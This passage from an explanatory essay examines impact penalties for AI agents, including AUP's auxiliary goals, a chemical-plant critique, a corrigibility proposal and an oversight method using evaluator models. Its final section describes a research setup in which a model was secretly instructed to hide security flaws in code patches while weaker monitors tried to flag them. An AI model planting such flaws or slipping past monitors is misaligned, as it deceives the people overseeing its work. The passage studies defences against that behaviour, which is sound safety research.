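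Turner also agreed with Barnett that the auxiliary goals can be slightly wrong. A robot that pursued a reward for every vase in the house would fill the bedrooms with vases. As an auxiliary goal, the same reward doesn't cause this damage, and it still registers a broken vase if the robot can't get a replacement.

Leaving something out of the auxiliary goals is more dangerous than giving it the wrong weight. The agent looks for actions with a high reward and a low penalty, so it will tend to find ones that affect whatever the goals leave out. Designers can therefore be fairly careless about the weights, as long as the goals depend to some extent on each thing that matters.

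### The chemical plant

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) argue in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that a penalty also has to distinguish good changes from bad ones. They imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and earns more reward the faster the plant produces chemicals. It can choose among several reactions with different waste products. The designers want to limit the plant's effect on its surroundings, so they penalize the mass of waste it releases, compared with leaving the plant idle.

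Suppose an AI running a chemical plant can choose between a reaction that releases 1 kilogram of poison and one that releases 50 kilograms of oxygen, and both earn a reward of 10. If the penalty is λ per kilogram released, the poison reaction scores 10 − λ and the oxygen reaction scores 10 − 50λ. The AI won't choose the oxygen reaction for any positive λ, because the poison reaction always scores higher. It runs the poison reaction when λ is below 10 and leaves the plant idle when λ is above 10.

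AUP doesn't weigh waste, so this version of the example doesn't apply to it directly. If the poison makes the maintenance crew ill and corrodes the cooling pipes, the AI will be less able to achieve many goals afterward. The oxygen drifts away and changes almost nothing. An AUP agent that understood this would choose the oxygen, even if its auxiliary goals were random.

But the result depends on what the AI's description of the world includes. If the poison flows into a river that the description leaves out, AUP misses it, just as it missed the poisonous gas. Adding the river to the description may not be enough. If the description is a list of features with random weights, a reaction that leaves harmless salt in four storage ponds gets four times the penalty of one that poisons the river, as with the four scuffs and the broken vase, so the AI chooses the poison again.

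Lindner and colleagues also worry that impact penalties can discourage good side effects. If the plant's AI found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, we would want it to do so, but an impact penalty encourages it not to interfere. AUP wouldn't necessarily penalize the removal, since removing the gas might not affect what the AI can do, but AUP wouldn't reward it either.

They write the penalties used by AUP and similar methods in one general form:

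Σ w_x × f(V_x(baseline state) − V_x(actual state)),

where each V_x gives the value of a state for one goal, w_x is that goal's weight, and f decides how to count gains and losses. In AUP, all the weights are equal and f is the absolute value. Designers could fix the chemical plant by adding a goal that requires clean river water and giving it a large weight. But they would need goals and weights that work in every state the AI might reach, and Lindner and colleagues conclude that this is "again prone to reward misspecification." The designers turned to an impact penalty because they couldn't write down a complete reward function, and now they have to write down something similar for the penalty.

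The task is probably easier the second time, because exaggeration in the auxiliary goals does little harm. Lindner and colleagues also suggest a way to use less information. The designers could have the AI stop and ask them when a penalty is large, instead of making it avoid the penalty. The auxiliary goals would then only determine when the AI asks, and a person would judge whether the change was good or bad. At the plant, someone would have to check the salt ponds more often than necessary, and the AI still wouldn't ask about a poison that didn't affect its auxiliary goals.

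### Ways of choosing the goals

We can compare some ways of choosing auxiliary goals using a room whose description records whether a vase is whole, whether the floor is scuffed, and which of 1,000 arrangements the air is in. The robot can arrange the air as it likes, but it can't mend the vase or remove a scuff. The table shows how much value an auxiliary goal loses per step on average, ignoring travel time.

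| Auxiliary goals | Loss from breaking the vase | Loss from scuffing the floor | What the designers assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| IID uniform rewards | 0.00025 | 0.00025 | Most recorded differences matter |
| Reaching each state | 0.5 | 0.5 | All recorded differences matter equally |
| Likely future tasks | 0.1 | 0.001 | They can predict the robot's later tasks |
| Five related jobs | 0.2 | 0 | These jobs use everything worth protecting |

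We suppose that one in ten future tasks needs an unbroken vase and one in a thousand needs an unmarked floor. We also suppose that one of the five related jobs is putting flowers in the vase and that none of them needs an unmarked floor.

Relative reachability gives each state its own goal, which is to reach that state. Breaking the vase makes half of the states unreachable, so the average loss across goals is 0.5, however many arrangements of the air there are. Unlike an IID goal, a goal of reaching one exact state gives no partial credit for reaching another. The signal therefore stays strong in a detailed world without using any information about values. However, the method also penalizes a scuff as much as a broken vase.

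Learning to reach every state is also difficult. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* used goals of this kind in small puzzles where an agent could get boxes permanently stuck. In puzzles with one, two and three boxes, agents with no auxiliary reward caused one, two and three side effects per episode. Agents that calculated the future-task reward exactly caused none in the two smaller puzzles, but the calculation ran out of memory in the largest. When a neural network estimated the values instead, agents averaged 0.22, 0.53 and 1.04 side effects per episode.

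Despite the method's name, these goals weren't tasks people are likely to assign. The paper leaves it to future work to learn a more realistic distribution from human feedback. Better weights would make a large difference. With them, the table's penalty for breaking the vase is a hundred times the penalty for scuffing the floor, while the first two methods penalize both equally.

Likely tasks still leave out some things that people value. Krakovna explained on AXRP that under this approach, breaking the vase wouldn't matter if nobody would ever need the room again. A vase that only its owner uses also gets no weight, because the tasks are the robot's. The husband's bathwater gets no weight either, because nobody would ever assign a task that needs it.

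With a short list of related jobs, designers don't have to predict every possible accident, because one job can depend on many things. For a cleaning robot, the list might include arranging flowers, setting the table for six and washing the windows. If the robot can still set the table for six, it hasn't broken the table, the chairs or too many of the plates.

The number of jobs the designers need depends on how much of the house each job uses. Suppose the house contains 200 things worth protecting, and each job uses a random 15 of them. Five jobs would cover about 32%, and 30 jobs would cover about 90%. Real jobs overlap more, since many of them use the kitchen table and hardly any use the photograph albums. The designers also have to choose jobs that fail when something is broken. If the robot could put the flowers in a jug instead, the flower job would no longer protect the vase.

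### When are auxiliary utilities diverse enough?

A more recent proposal appears to need much less from its designers. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes an AI assistant meant to stay *corrigible*, meaning that people can correct it or shut it down. The assistant has five separate objectives: deferring to people, keeping its off-switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing its task. Their weights are far enough apart that doing the task better can't make up for failing at the other four.

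The low-impact objective is a version of AUP for an assistant that can't see the whole state of the world. The assistant has a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. Each auxiliary utility u_i gives every state a number between 0 and 1. With k utilities, the penalty is

(1/k) × Σ |expected u_i under the current belief − expected u_i under the belief after acting|.

Unlike AUP, this formula uses the utilities of the states themselves, not the highest utilities the assistant could achieve from them. If the assistant moves a crate and could easily move it back, a utility that depends on the crate's position changes just as much as if the crate were stuck there.

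Nayebi writes that the proofs don't require any specific auxiliary utilities, and that diversity is enough to make the assistant avoid irreversible actions. The relevant step assumes that the assistant can always reach a penalty of zero, and shows that the best policy does so because the low-impact objective outweighs the task. It doesn't show that a penalty of zero means nothing important has changed. If every auxiliary utility gives the same number to a whole vase and a broken one, the assistant can break the vase without penalty, and the theorem still holds.

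For the assistant to be safe, "diverse" must therefore mean that at least one utility changes whenever something important changes permanently, not just that the utilities differ from each other. Random utilities meet this condition almost too easily. If the assistant knows exactly which state it is in before and after an action, a single IID utility will change whenever the state does, because two random numbers are practically never equal.

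Changes are harder to detect under uncertainty. Suppose a utility gives three states the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Its expected value is 0.5 both when you are sure of the middle state and when you think the other two are equally likely, so it stays the same if you move from one belief to the other. With m states, it takes m − 1 suitably independent utilities to detect every possible change in belief, and enough random draws would provide them.

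A penalty based on random utilities also counts changes nobody minds, and the weights give the low-impact objective priority over the task. By Nayebi's formula, if the task's utility lies between −1 and 1 and the smallest possible penalty above zero is 0.1, the low-impact objective needs more than 20 times the weight of the task. With one IID utility over 1,000 states, the smallest difference in utility between two states is about one millionth on average, so the low-impact objective needs about 2 million times the weight of the task, and the assistant would give up any task to avoid even a trivial change, such as moving a pencil.

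To be useful, the assistant needs utilities that stay the same when it does its work and change when it does harm. Choosing them requires knowing what people care about, so the theorem is still subject to Shah's trilemma. Nayebi suggests measuring impact in practice by the distance between a language model's internal representations of two situations. We would then need to know whether these representations change more for a broken vase than for a pencil.

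### Evaluators instead of goals

Overman and Bayati accept that information about values needs a source, and they use other AI models as evaluators to supply it. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, replaces AUP's Q-values with the evaluators' scores and replaces the no-op with a cautious default action.

The method also adjusts λ as the agent works. The designers choose a target rate of harm, α, and a step size, η. After each action, they observe a loss ℓ, which in the simplest case is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it wasn't, and then set

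new λ = old λ + η × (ℓ − α).

With α at 5% and η at 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. One harmful action therefore raises λ as much as 19 harmless ones lower it, which keeps the long-run rate of harmful actions near one in 20. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss can't stay above the target for long, even if someone chooses the most difficult situations possible. The proof assumes that the default action is always harmless, that every other action has some penalty, and that the designers see each loss.

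One test used 300 real software problems from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark for coding agents. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. For about half of the problems, it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each saw a patch and four random files from the project and scored how suspicious the patch looked. The default was the lowest-effort patch, which never had a planted flaw.

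The last column of the table shows what we would expect if the designers ignored the evaluators and chose between the most and least thorough patches by flipping a coin weighted to give the same rate of flawed patches. This column isn't from the paper.

| Target | Flawed patches used | Problems solved | Solved with a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
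| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method hit its targets closely, but it could have done so even if the evaluators couldn't recognize a flawed patch, because λ would have risen until the agent used the default often enough. Better evaluators should let the agent solve more problems at the same rate of harm, and by that measure these evaluators beat the coin by only one to four problems out of 300.

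The evaluators seem to have helped more in text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels unethical choices. Five evaluators scored each choice for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. In *Pendragon Rising*, a target of 10% cut violations from 30.0% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of its reward. A proportional mix of the cautious and unrestricted agents would have kept about 69%.

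Adjusting λ helps more clearly when conditions change. In another coding test, the chance of a planted flaw rose from 20% to 80% partway through. With a target of 5%, the method let through 6.1% during the bad period, compared with 18.2% for a majority vote whose threshold also adapted. Overman and Bayati also compared their method with ordinary AUP in a gridworld where the number of animals increased in summer. At almost the same rate of harmful steps, the agent earned a reward of 70 with an adjustable λ and 62 with a fixed one. The auxiliary goals there were to avoid harming each of eight species, so they covered exactly what the designers wanted to protect.

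In all of these tests, the designers supply information about values when they tell the evaluators what to look for or give them goals about particular species, when they decide what counts as a loss, and when they choose a default they believe is harmless. Of these three inputs, AUP with random goals needs only the default.

The method also doesn't try to prevent every catastrophe. Because λ falls after each harmless action, the agent takes greater risks until something goes wrong. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a long-run rate isn't well suited to very rare disasters, and recommend monitoring individual actions for those. A 5% target may be acceptable for removable patches but not for irreversible harm.
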